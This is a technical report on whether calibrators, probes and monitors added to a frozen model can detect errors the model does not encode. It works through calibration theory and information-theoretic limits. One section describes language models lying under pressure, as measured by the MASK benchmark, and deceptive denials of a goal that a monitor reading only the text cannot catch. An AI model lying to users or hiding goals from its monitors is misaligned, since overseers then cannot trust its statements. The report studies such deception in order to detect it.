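# Whether calibrators and monitors added to a frozen model can detect failures the model does not encode

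## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Engineers often keep a deployed neural network's weights fixed for a long time and attach smaller components to it. Calibrators correct the network's confidence in its answers. Monitors check its inputs, outputs or internal computations and flag apparent failures. Researchers disagree about whether either component can detect failures that the network does not encode, and much of the disagreement is about what "encode" means.

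Suppose a language model is given the text "Barack Obama was born in the city of" and continues with "Chicago", at a probability of 95%. The right answer is Honolulu. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses this completion as its example of an error that arises because two names often occur together in the training text. If the people who run the model cannot retrain it, they can pass its 95% through a correcting function, which might turn it into 81%. Or they can add a second system that takes in the question, the answer or the numbers inside the network, and outputs a warning. The question is whether either addition can detect a failure that the model does not encode.

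Here, a component "knows" that an answer is wrong only in the sense that its output varies with whether the answer is wrong. An addition can know more than the model in this sense by reading something that the model's own score leaves out. It can also benefit from labels, because it is fitted on cases already marked right or wrong, and the model may never have had such marks for its own answers. Some monitors also have their own knowledge or tools, such as a search engine. When an addition catches an error, it matters a great deal which of these advantages made that possible.

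### Scores, probes and how to grade them

A *frozen model* is a trained model whose weights no longer change, such as one that a hospital downloads and runs unmodified. A *post-hoc calibrator* is a function, fitted after training, that maps the model's scores to corrected probabilities. The usual example is temperature scaling, which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared with more elaborate methods in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* and often found the most effective. A classifier computes a raw number, called a logit, for each possible answer, and the softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by the same number, T. The engineer chooses the T that maximizes the average log probability of the right answers on labelled examples held back from training. A T above 1 makes the probabilities more even without changing which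 answer ranks first.

In a choice between two answers, T = 2 lowers a confidence of 95% to about 81%, whether the answer is right or wrong. *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (Joy, Pinto and colleagues, 2022) criticizes temperature scaling because it typically lowers confidence in correct and incorrect predictions alike, though it usually improves average calibration over a test set. For the answer "Chicago", 81% may be a more accurate confidence, but the answer doesn't change.

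*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of 100 answers that a calibrated model gives at 80%, about 80 are right. In symbols, with $\hat{Y}$ the model's answer, $Y$ the true one and $\hat{P}$ the stated confidence, perfect calibration means

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

The common measure of calibration, expected calibration error, groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighting each bin by its size. Guo and colleagues reduced this error from 16.5% to 1.3% on one 110-layer image classifier by fitting the single number T.

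*Discrimination* is a separate virtue: how well a score separates failures from successes, whatever its scale. A quiz model that is right 70% of the time and attaches 70% to every answer is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence is useless for picking out the mistakes. The standard measure is the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Say that two wrong answers have risk scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three right answers have 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. That makes six pairs of a wrong and a right answer, the wrong one scores higher in five of them, and the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Only the order counts. A calibrator that stretches or squeezes the scale without reordering any cases leaves the AUROC exactly where it was. (Temperature scaling behaves this way when there are two possible answers. With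 more, it can swap some cases, because the top probability then depends on all the logits.)

A monitor that must either flag a case or clear it needs another measure. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of bad cases it flags and the share of good cases it clears, and guessing also scores 0.5 on this measure. If 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, a monitor that never flags anything has an ordinary accuracy of 95% but a balanced accuracy of 0.5. A monitor that flags 40 of the 50 wrong answers and clears 855 of the 950 correct ones has a lower ordinary accuracy, 89.5%, but a balanced accuracy of 0.85. It also raises 95 false alarms along with its 40 correct flags, which isn't obvious from either accuracy figure.

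A *monitor*, then, is a detector separate from the model that reads the model's inputs, outputs, reasoning text or activations and flags failures. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, for instance, have a language model read the record of another model's actions and give each step a suspicion score from 0 to 100. *Activations* are the numbers that a network computes internally while it processes an input, such as the long list of values that one layer holds for the word "Obama". A *probe* is a small classifier that someone trains on activations to predict a property. To build one for errors, an engineer runs the frozen model on a few thousand questions with known answers, stores the activations $h$ from some layer, marks each answer right or wrong, and fits weights $w$ and $b$ so that

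$$P(\text{wrong} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model itself is untouched. A probe that succeeds shows that the information is there. A probe that fails is harder to interpret, because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out, either the information is absent or the probe is too weak to extract it.

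### Four places where a failure can show

Failures differ in where their traces can be read. A result about one case seldom applies to another, so each case needs a name.

In a *wrong-scale failure*, the model's scores rank cases correctly but give the wrong probabilities. For example, a spam filter might assign "99% spam" to a batch of mail that is 90% spam, and "80% spam" to a batch that is about 67% spam. A calibrator with enough labelled mail can correct these percentages using only the score.

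An *activations-only failure* leaves a trace in a network's activations but not in its score. Suppose a photo app that looks for cats gives the same high score to a real cat and a porcelain one. No function of the score could separate the two pictures, but a probe may be able to if the activations encode the glaze and the shelf. There is good evidence that models lose this kind of information between the activations and the output. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked three vision-language models whether an image contained a given object, and trained linear probes to recover other facts about the scene. Probes on the activations recovered nearly everything except the target's position with close to perfect accuracy, including the colours and number of objects that the question did not mention. The logits for "yes" and "no" carried mainly what affected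 the answer, such as noise in the image. Probes given more of the output logits recovered more of the scene, so whether a failure is activations-only depends on how much of the output one counts as the score. These probes were trained to recover properties of pictures, so the results leave open whether the extra information in the activations includes the model's errors.

In an *input-only failure*, the input and what the model has learned would together be enough to expose the mistake, but the mistake can't be read from the activations. For example, suppose a model adds up a long supermarket receipt and gets the total wrong by two euros. A pocket calculator can find the error because every price is in the input, but a probe on the activations finds nothing.

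An *outside-fact failure* depends on something found in neither the input nor the model. For example, a model gives a pharmacy's closing time as eight o'clock, but the pharmacy has closed at six since Monday. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) discusses a classification of errors by cause that separates outdated knowledge of this sort from failures of reasoning. The two need different remedies. Rechecking the reasoning won't correct the closing time, which someone has to check at the pharmacy or on its website.

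Even so, a monitor with no outside evidence can learn from labelled examples that answers about opening hours are often wrong, and assign a high risk to all of them, including the answer about the pharmacy. This warning is about the type of question and contains no information about this particular pharmacy, but it will raise the AUROC on any test set that mixes questions about opening hours with questions about capital cities. A respectable AUROC therefore does not by itself show that a detector can identify which individual answers are wrong.

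The Chicago answer is hard to classify. Cheang and colleagues report that when a strong but misleading association produces a wrong answer, the activations largely overlap with those of correct recall, so examining them may not make the classification easier. The failure is input-only if the model would produce "Honolulu" under some other wording. If the birthplace never entered the model's weights, it is an outside-fact failure, and no method applied to the model will recover the birthplace.

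### Two senses of "encode"

Everything so far has leaned on the word "readable", and readable for whom is where the literature divides.

In the strict sense, activations encode a property if they carry any statistical trace of it. The measure is mutual information,

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R),$$

the amount by which knowing the activations $R$ reduces uncertainty about the property $T$, for a reader with unlimited computing power. This sense is very generous. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show that the activations of a language model such as BERT contain exactly as much information about a linguistic property as the original sentence does. Their argument needs only the mild assumption that different sentences produce different activations, and sets aside the limited precision of computer arithmetic. If no two inputs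 collide, an unlimited reader can work back from the activations to the sentence, and then do anything that it could have done with the sentence.

Applied to errors, this leaves no cases in the input-only situation. The wrong receipt total follows from the prices, and the activations determine the prices, so the activations "encode" the mistake. The Chicago error also counts as encoded, because mutual information assumes a reader who already has the full joint distribution of questions and right answers, which is in effect the answer key. Only facts that vary while the input stays the same, such as this week's closing time, do not count as encoded.

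The practical sense asks whether a *given* reader can use the trace. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from intercepted messages in cipher. On Shannon's account the messages carry a great deal of information about the enemy's plans, and an analyst without the key can do next to nothing with them. Xu and colleagues therefore fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors, for example all linear probes, and define usable information as the drop in the best achievable prediction loss when members of that family may look at $X$:

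$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average logarithmic loss that any predictor in the family achieves when given $X$, and $\varnothing$ means that the predictor is given no input. If the family contains every possible function, the definition reduces to mutual information. With a smaller family, computation can create usable information, as decryption does for the analyst, although it cannot increase mutual information.

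Whether an added calibrator or monitor can detect failures the model does not encode depends on the sense of "encode". In the strict sense, an addition that reads only what the model read can detect almost nothing that the model does not encode. In the practical sense, it may be able to detect much more, because it can process the same text in ways the model did not.

Researchers do not always say which sense of "encoded" they mean. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, quotes an early paper that concludes from a failed probe that a property is "not encoded" and, in the same sentence, weakens this to "not encoded in a useful way". Researchers also disagree about whether a successful probe shows that the activations encode the answer. Some worried that a powerful probe might learn the task rather than find the answer in the activations, so they proposed training the same probe on random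 labels and trusting it only if it does much better on the real ones. Pimentel and colleagues reply that learning the task and finding it encoded are the same thing in terms of information, so one should use the best probe available. Barez and colleagues share the earlier worry and distinguish what can be computed from an activation from what the activation encodes. Pimentel's approach is reasonable for somebody who only wants to catch errors, provided the probe keeps working on new cases. It is a poor guide to what the model represents, because a large enough probe on the receipt example would do the arithmetic itself.

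A narrower version of the practical sense requires that the model itself be able to use the information. *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats carrying information and being exploitable by the system as separate conditions for representation. A probe tests only whether the information is there. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) counts this as a general problem for probing, which relies on activity that correlates with the world whether or not that activity plays any role later in the network. A model may therefore carry a usable sign of its own error without using it, and adding a probe is most useful in that case.

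### Honest error and deception

The failures discussed so far are honest errors. This report also covers harmful or deceptive acts, which relate differently to what the model encodes.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes lying from being mistaken by comparing the truth, the model's belief and the model's statement. A model is inaccurate when its belief differs from the truth, and it lies when it states something that differs from its belief so that somebody will accept it. The paper's working definition of belief is the answer a model gives consistently when nothing pushes it to deceive. One test item concerns the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. A model has lied if it answers 11.4% to a neutral question but gives a lower figure when the prompt supplies a motive. If it answers 9% both times, it is wrong but honest. Across 27 models available by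 early 2025, the rank correlation with training compute was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty. The sample is modest and covers five model families, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that lying and being mistaken are one defect.

Work on detecting deception has moved towards the same distinction. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) recommends that a falsehood detector target known falsehoods, where the model states the opposite of what it believes, rather than statements that merely happen to be false. The grading rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) likewise do not count a misread option or a miscalculation as deception without separate evidence of an attempt to mislead. Hollinsworth and colleagues credit a model with a belief if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model states it once the pressure to say otherwise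 is gone, or if training is known to have instilled it. On their definition, a knowing falsehood can be true, because the model may assert something it believes is false and happen to be right. A perfect lie detector would therefore flag some correct answers that a perfect error detector would pass.

A statement counts as a lie in this sense only if something in the conversation or the weights supports the contrary belief. An honest mistake, such as the Chicago answer, can occur without that support. A model may therefore represent its deceptions but not its errors, so a probe's success at detecting deceptions is little evidence that it can detect errors. Even when a model lies, the contrary belief may not be active at that moment, or may not take a form that a small probe can read. Some harmful behaviour also comes from honest error rather than deception, as when an agent deletes the wrong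 folder because it misunderstood an instruction.

A deceptive model often has information that its monitor lacks. Hollinsworth and colleagues describe two models that were each trained to have a goal. Both deny having one particular goal, and their visible text is the same, but the denial is true for one and a lie for the other. A monitor that sees only this text cannot tell which model is lying, however capable it is. It needs access to the activations or to each model's training history.

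## What can be proved about correcting a model's scores

A calibrator that receives only a score has much the same limitation as the monitor that receives only the text of a denial. The calibrator must return the same number for a right answer and a wrong one whenever their scores are equal. Most of what researchers have proved about score correction follows from this.

From here on, $X$ is the input, $Y$ is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the score $S$ is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. The calibrator turns $S$ into $g(S)$.

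### What labelled examples add

Information theory has a general result, the *data processing inequality*, which in this setting takes the form

$$I(Y; g(S)) \le I(Y; S).$$

In words, a function of the score carries no more information about whether the answer is right than the score itself does. The proof splits the information that $S$ and $g(S)$ together carry about $Y$ in two ways:

$$I(Y;S) + I(Y;g(S)\mid S) = I(Y;g(S)) + I(Y;S\mid g(S)).$$

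Anyone who has $S$ can compute $g(S)$, so seeing $g(S)$ adds no information and the second term on the left is zero. The second term on the right cannot be negative, because information is never negative. Dropping both terms leaves the inequality. If $g$ is one-to-one, one can recover $S$ from $g(S)$, so the two sides of the inequality are equal.

The inequality still applies when the calibrator is fitted on labels that the model may never have had, because the fitted calibrator $g$ is a fixed function and the inequality holds for every function, including the best one. The labels do add information, but only about other cases. An engineer can use them to learn how scores relate to outcomes across a population, for example that answers scored 0.95 are right only 80% of the time, but not to tell which of two answers scored 0.95 is wrong.

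For Sun, Song and Hero, in *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers*, the best recalibrator is

$$h^*(s) = P(Y = 1 \mid S = s),$$

and estimating it is an ordinary regression of outcomes on scores. They study uniform-mass binning, which sorts the labelled answers by score, cuts the list into bins with equal numbers of answers, and replaces each score with the share of right answers in its bin. More bins keep more of the distinctions between scores but leave fewer labels for estimating each share. Sun and colleagues assume that the chance of being right never falls as the score rises, and that it does not jump too sharply. The best number of bins then grows roughly as the cube root of the number of labels, $n$, and their upper bound on the mean squared distance from $h^*$ shrinks roughly as $n^{-2/3}$. Making that bound ten times smaller takes about 32 times as many labels. With unlimited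 labels the engineer would have $h^*$ exactly, and $h^*$ still treats equal scores alike.

### How the loss divides

The Brier score can measure the loss from treating answers with equal scores alike. For one answer it equals $(S-Y)^2$. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that it is lowest on average for a forecaster who states the true probabilities.

Two more probabilities are needed. Let $C = P(Y=1\mid S)$ be the share of right answers among cases with the same score, and let $Q = P(Y=1 \mid X)$ be the chance of a right answer given everything in the input. Now write the error $S-Y$ as $(S-C)+(C-Q)+(Q-Y)$, square it and take the average. The cross terms vanish, because $Y$ averages to $Q$ among cases with the same input, and $Q$ averages to $C$ among cases with the same score. This leaves

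$$E[(S-Y)^2] = \underbrace{E[(S-C)^2]}_{\text{miscalibration}} + \underbrace{E[(C-Q)^2]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{E[Q(1-Q)]}_{\text{irreducible uncertainty}}.$$

Miscalibration is the loss from stating a probability that differs from the observed frequency. Grouping loss is the variance of the true probabilities among cases that share a score. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) illustrates grouping loss with a calibrated classifier that gives a group of people a 60% risk of cancer. Everyone in one subgroup may have cancer and only 20% in another, so the score is far from each person's risk even though it is correct for the group as a whole.

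Suppose that a model answers 200 questions and gives every answer a score of 0.95. Half of the questions are about capital cities, and the model gets 95 of those 100 right. The other half are about shop opening hours, and it gets 65 right. Suppose also that nothing else about a question helps predict whether the model will get it right. The squared-error loss is $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ for a right answer and $0.95^2 = 0.9025$ for a wrong one, so with 160 right and 40 wrong the average loss is 0.1825. A calibrator learns from labels that these answers are right 80% of the time and changes every score to 0.80. A corrector that also receives the topic can output 0.95 for capitals and 0.65 for opening hours.

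| What corrects the score | Output for capitals | Output for opening hours | Brier loss | AUROC for finding errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.1825 | 0.50 |
| A function of the score | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.1600 | 0.50 |
| A corrector that sees the topic | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.1375 | 0.73 |

In this example miscalibration and grouping loss happen to be equal, at $0.15^2 = 0.0225$ each, and the remaining 0.1375 is irreducible. Recalibration removes all of the miscalibration but leaves the grouping loss unchanged.

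To compute the AUROC, we pair each wrong answer with each right one, which gives $40 \times 160 = 6{,}400$ pairs. With the topic known, the wrong answer has the higher risk in 3,325 pairs and the lower risk in 325. The other 2,750 are ties, which count half, so the AUROC is $4{,}700/6{,}400$, or about 0.73. The recalibrated scores don't rank the answers, so someone with time to check 100 by hand would have to pick them at random and would find about 20 of the 40 errors. Checking the answers about opening hours instead would find 35.

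*Decomposing Probabilistic Scores Reliability, Information Loss and Uncertainty* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) derives the same three-part split for every proper scoring rule. With the logarithmic loss, the grouping term is exactly $I(Y;X\mid S)$, the information about success that is in the input but not in the score. In the example, this is about 0.11 bits per answer. The data processing inequality and the loss decomposition therefore describe the same limit, which is that no $g(S)$ can recover information lost between $X$ and $S$.

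They also show that the word "irreducible" is relative to what the input contains. Suppose that an inspector has further facts $Z$, such as the notice on the shop door, and that $\Pi$ is the chance of a right answer given those facts. The irreducible part then splits again,

$$E[Q(1-Q)] = E[(Q-\Pi)^2] + E[\Pi(1-\Pi)],$$

and only the last piece stays out of the inspector's reach. Outside-fact failures contribute to the term $E[(Q-\Pi)^2]$.

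Grouping loss is hard to measure because the true chances $Q$ are unknown. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that any division of the inputs into regions gives a lower bound on it. If answers scored 0.7 are right 60% of the time in one half of the inputs and 80% in the other, the grouping loss at that score is at least 0.01. The bound ignores differences within each half, so a poor division can give a small bound even when the grouping loss is large. Using such estimates, they found grouping loss in pre-trained vision and language networks, most clearly on data unlike the training data.

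The decomposition implies that a low calibration error is weak evidence of a useful score. Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, go further and argue that calibration metrics should not be used to judge or compare systems. They would compare systems by their average proper score and keep calibration loss as a diagnostic for developers, since it measures how much a post-hoc calibrator would improve that score. The example supports their argument, because a corrector that outputs 0.90 for capitals and 0.70 for opening hours is miscalibrated on both, yet its Brier loss of 0.14 is lower than the perfectly calibrated constant's 0.16. However, the Brier score is an imperfect measure of how well a system picks out errors, because it also reflects calibration. In the example, calibration lowered the Brier loss from 0.1825 to 0.16 but did not make any errors easier to find.

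### Ranking after recalibration

In symbols, the AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC} = P(S_{\text{wrong}} < S_{\text{right}}) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(S_{\text{wrong}} = S_{\text{right}}),$$

where $S_{\text{wrong}}$ and $S_{\text{right}}$ are the scores of a randomly chosen wrong answer and a randomly chosen right one. If $g$ is strictly increasing, $g(a) < g(b)$ holds exactly when $a < b$ does, so every comparison comes out as before and the AUROC cannot change. A map that is merely non-decreasing can also turn differences into ties. Binning methods do this routinely, and *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) reports a clear case: the version of histogram binning that gave the best calibration overall lowered the AUROC in most of its tests.

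A calibrator that can change the order of the scores can improve error detection. Suppose that a model scores 100 answers at 0.6 and 100 at 0.8, and that 90 of the first hundred are right but only 70 of the second. The higher score goes with more errors, and the model's AUROC for finding errors is 0.34. The function $h^*$ maps 0.6 to 0.9 and 0.8 to 0.7, which reverses the order and raises the AUROC to 0.66. The calibrator reads only the score, and $I(Y;S)$ is unchanged, but it has learned from the labels which score goes with more errors. No function of the score can rank the answers better than $h^*$ does. The claim that calibration never improves error detection is therefore correct for increasing maps, which include most popular calibrators, but not for all calibrators.

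Temperature scaling is a special case because it works on the logits. With two possible answers whose logits differ by $\Delta$, the confidence in the preferred one is $1/(1+e^{-\Delta/T})$. This rises with $\Delta$ at every temperature, so the order of the inputs is fixed. With more answers, let $\Delta_j$ be the gap between the top logit and the logit of rival $j$. The top probability is then

$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_j e^{-\Delta_j/T}}.$$

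At a low temperature the closest rival dominates the sum. At a high temperature all the rivals count almost equally, so the sum depends on their average distance. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives a three-class example with two inputs, one with logits −2, −3 and −3 and the other with 0, −0.1 and −3. Raising $T$ from 1 to 3 changes their top probabilities from 0.576 and 0.512 to 0.411 and 0.428, which reverses their order. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example with four classes and three images, in which the order changes one way at a temperature of 0.3 and another way at 3.

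Temperature scaling can reorder inputs by top probability without violating the data processing inequality, because it receives the whole list of logits, which holds information about the rivals that the top probability alone does not show. Temperature has no effect on a ranking by the largest logit, or by the margin between the two largest, as *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (2023) notes. Two inputs swap places if their sums over rivals cross at a temperature between 1 and the fitted temperature, and how many pairs do so has to be measured. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* limits the effect to a vanishingly small set of inputs, those whose sums are exactly equal at the fitted temperature, but exact equality marks only the temperature at which two inputs cross. The swaps need not improve the ranking, because engineers usually choose $T$ to fit the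 probabilities instead.

### How far guarantees reach

This report has so far treated $h^*$ as something that labels will eventually reveal. In *Distribution-free binary classification*, Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) ask whether a calibration method can be guaranteed to get close to $h^*$ for every model and every data distribution. They call a method *distribution-free asymptotically calibrated* if, for some failure probability $\alpha$ below 0.5, it has an error margin that holds whatever the model and data and shrinks to zero as the number of labels grows. Their main negative result is that no injective method, meaning one that never maps two different scores to the same output, has this property. The result applies to Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the scores, and to temperature scaling in this two-class setting.

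An injective map leaves the groups of equal scores unchanged, so if the corrected score were always within $\varepsilon$ of the true frequency, the corrected score plus or minus $\varepsilon$ would be a valid confidence interval for $P(Y=1\mid S)$ under every distribution. When scores are continuous, though, practically no two labelled examples share a score. A finite sample then cannot distinguish a distribution in which every answer is a fair coin toss from one in which each exact score has a fixed outcome and the outcomes vary very irregularly across scores. The true frequency at each score is 0.5 under the first distribution and either 0 or 1 under the second. An interval that is valid under both has to be wide, and by the theorem, its average width is at least $0.5-\alpha$ for some distribution. With $\alpha = 0.1$, that width is at least 0.4, so the guaranteed margin $\varepsilon$ cannot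 be below 0.2, however many labels there are.

Binning avoids this problem because it puts many scores into one bin. If a bin holds 400 labelled answers and 80% of them are right, the standard error of that share is two percentage points, whatever pattern the outcomes follow inside the bin. Gupta and colleagues prove that uniform-mass binning is distribution-free calibrated, with an error that shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{B/n}$ for $B$ bins and $n$ labels. However, binning loses some discrimination because answers that had different scores now share one, and grouping loss can only rise.

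Temperature scaling can work well on real data despite the theorem. Real scores seldom relate to outcomes in a wildly irregular way, and the impossibility does not hold if we assume a smooth relation. But the theorem shows that the good results depend on such an assumption. Gupta and colleagues also point out that the usual binned estimate of calibration error is provably too low for calibrators with continuous outputs, so the 1.3% that Guo and colleagues measured after temperature scaling may somewhat understate the true error.

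A more positive result connects calibration to what a corrector could still gain. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, begin with a simple equivalence: a score is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function of it has a lower expected loss, for any strictly proper loss. They then prove an approximate version. The *smooth calibration error* is

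$$\text{smCE} = \sup_{\eta}\, E[(Y - S)\,\eta(S)],$$

where $\eta$ ranges over functions with values between −1 and 1 that never change faster than their input. It is large if some gently varying function of the score can predict the direction of the model's errors. The *post-processing gap*, pGap, is the most that one can save in Brier loss by adding such a gently varying correction to the score. The theorem is

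$$\text{smCE}^2 \le \text{pGap} \le 2\,\text{smCE}.$$

Both bounds follow from expanding the square in the Brier loss. Adding $\eta(S)$ to the score changes the loss by $-2E[(Y-S)\eta(S)] + E[\eta(S)^2]$. The first term lowers the loss by at most twice the smooth calibration error, and the second is never negative, which gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, suppose the correlation of $\eta$ with the errors is $\beta$, and add $\beta\eta(S)$ instead. The first term then lowers the loss by $2\beta^2$ and the second raises it by at most $\beta^2$, so the loss falls by at least $\beta^2$. In the example with 200 answers, the smooth calibration error is 0.15, and recalibration lowered the loss by exactly its square, 0.0225.

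Błasiok and colleagues use the theorem to suggest why many recent networks are well calibrated without any correction. A deep network can easily build a gentle function of its output with an extra layer, so if such a function could still reduce the loss, training would be unfinished. This is a heuristic, and they show that minimizing a proper loss does not guarantee calibration in general. In one of their examples, logistic regression trained on two overlapping groups of points is badly miscalibrated, while the constant prediction 0.5 is perfectly calibrated. That constant therefore has a post-processing gap of zero, yet it ranks no case above any other, so a small gap does not show that a model's scores can help find its errors.

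The guarantee also depends on the loss. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) proves that a score with arbitrarily small smooth calibration error can still do far worse than some function of it, if the loss penalizes being on the wrong side of a threshold. For example, a model might give 0.49 to every right answer and 0.51 to every wrong one, with half its answers right. The smooth calibration error is only about 0.005, because it is measured with functions that change slowly and so barely differ between 0.49 and 0.51. But someone who accepts answers scored above 0.5 and rejects the rest is wrong every time, and would be right every time if the two scores were swapped.

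Gopalan and colleagues recover a guarantee by adding random noise to the score before anyone acts on it. With noise of up to 0.1 either way, 45% of the decisions in this example are correct. The noisy score is then compared only with correctors that also start from noisy scores, so the swap compares less favorably.

In practice a calibrator serves users whose losses its maker does not know. For that situation Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, study the *calibration decision loss*, the most that any user with a bounded proper loss could gain by applying some function from a permitted family $\mathcal{K}$:

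$$\text{CDL}_{\mathcal{K}} = \sup_{\ell,\, \kappa \in \mathcal{K}} E[\ell(S, Y) - \ell(\kappa(S), Y)].$$

If $\mathcal{K}$ contains every function, no finite sample is enough to estimate this quantity. Restricting $\mathcal{K}$ to gently varying functions does not help, which is surprising given the theorem about smooth calibration. The threshold is again the reason, because a gently varying function can stay near 0.5 and cross it any number of times, and so can produce any pattern of decisions. Restricting $\mathcal{K}$ to increasing functions makes the estimate feasible, because an increasing function crosses the threshold only once.

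The same paper gives a guarantee for isotonic regression, a standard calibrator that starts from the observed frequency at each score and averages any neighbours that are out of order. If equal numbers of answers scored 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 are right 50%, 70% and 60% of the time, it outputs 50%, 65% and 65%. Given enough labels, this one map does about as well as the best increasing map for every bounded proper loss at once. Despite this guarantee, isotonic regression cannot reverse a wrong order; it can only replace it with a tie. That fits the comparison in *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes*, where isotonic regression had the best AUROC of the methods tried.

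### When the corrector also reads the input

These limits all assume that the corrector uses only the score. If it also uses the input, the bound becomes $I(Y; g(S,X)) \le I(Y;X)$, and it could correct the grouping loss too.

*Multicalibration* is a systematic way of doing this. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced it as a protection against discrimination, because a score can be calibrated over a whole population but wrong for a group within it. The engineer chooses subsets of the inputs, which may overlap, and requires the predictions to be approximately calibrated within each one. In the example, choosing "questions about capitals" and "questions about opening hours" as subsets rules out a score of 0.80 for everything. The paper proves that if the subsets are not too small, a suitable predictor exists, is only slightly more complex than the description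 of the subsets, and can be learned from labelled samples.

A common procedure searches for a subset and a score level where the average outcome differs from the prediction, shifts the predictions there by the difference, and repeats. If these cases make up a fraction $m$ of the data and the difference is $\delta$, the shift lowers the Brier loss by $m\delta^2$. Moving the predictions for the opening hours from 0.95 to 0.65 lowers the loss by $0.5 \times 0.3^2 = 0.045$, from 0.1825 to 0.1375. Because the loss cannot fall below zero, only a limited number of sizeable corrections can occur.

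Another approach is to train a second model to predict the residuals $Y - S$ from the input, then add its output to the score. The best possible residual model outputs $Q - S$, so the sum is $Q$, which has no miscalibration or grouping loss. With finite data, the second model removes only part of these errors, and it can increase them if it fits noise.

*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about a closely related case, in which a second model predicts the frozen model's loss. A probability forecast already implies an estimate of its own loss, which for the Brier score is $S(1-S)$. After recalibration to 0.80, the implied estimate is 0.16. This matches the average loss, so no function of the score can improve on it. But the actual loss is 0.07 on capitals and 0.25 on opening hours, and a second model that reads the question can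 learn this difference. The paper shows that whenever a second model predicts the loss better than the implied estimate does, the frozen model is not multicalibrated. The converse also holds, except where the loss doesn't depend on the outcome. A forecast of 0.5 has a Brier loss of 0.25 whatever happens, so a loss predictor cannot detect an error there even if the forecast is badly off. In the paper's experiments, the advantage of loss predictors over the implied estimate grew with the base model's multicalibration error.

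This equivalence implies that if an error predictor attached to a frozen model beats the model's own estimate of its error, the same information could have improved the model's probabilities. Gollakota and colleagues draw this conclusion for networks trained with a separate output that predicts their own loss. At the end of training, either that output adds little or the main prediction is not as good as it could be. They expect a lasting advantage when the error predictor has features that the model never had. For example, a hospital using a model trained on X-rays can give the error predictor the doctor's observations and the patient's history.

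A corrector that reads the input is not a calibrator under the definition that Charpentier and Fernandes Machado use, because a post-hoc recalibrator is a function of the score alone. Gupta and colleagues give a reason for this restriction. They show that every calibrated predictor consists of a partition of the inputs and a probability for each part. Ordinary calibration takes the partition from the frozen model, grouping inputs with equal scores, and estimates only the probabilities. A corrector that reads the input creates a new partition, and deciding which inputs belong together is most of what prediction involves. Such a corrector may even outperform the model at the model's own task. If there are two possible answers and the corrected probability that the model is right falls below 50%, the other answer is more likely to be correct.

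Multicalibration can arguably still be called calibration, because it also requires stated probabilities to match observed frequencies and changes the model's scores only where labels show a discrepancy. With two broad topics that description is fair, since the corrected scores still come almost entirely from the frozen model. As the collection of subsets grows, the requirement approaches exact equality between the output and $Q$. A reader with unlimited computation then no longer needs the score $S$, since $S$ is itself a function of $X$. Multicalibration can therefore range from a light correction of the old predictor to a completely new one, and the name does not indicate where a given system falls in that range.

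An engineer can find out roughly where a corrector gets its information about errors by retraining it with every score set to the same constant. If its error detection barely gets worse, the corrector is predicting the model's failures from the input and its labels, without using the model's confidence.

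## What can be proved about detecting errors from activations, inputs and reasoning text

A corrector that reads the input can remove loss that no function of the score can remove. If the corrector has unlimited computing power, the network's activations add nothing further, because the network computes them from that input.

### What activations add to the input

Let $X$ be everything the model has read, including its own output so far. Let $R$ be the activations, and let $Y$ again be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The weights of a frozen model don't change, so $R$ is a fixed function of $X$, just as a recalibrated score is a function of the original one. Once $X$ is known, $R$ therefore adds no information about $Y$, which is written $I(Y;R\mid X) = 0$.

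If the model picks its words at random, the argument requires $X$ to include those words, because the activations would otherwise contain information that $X$ does not. It also requires the reader to have the weights of the model that produced the text, because two models can give the same denial when only one of them is lying.

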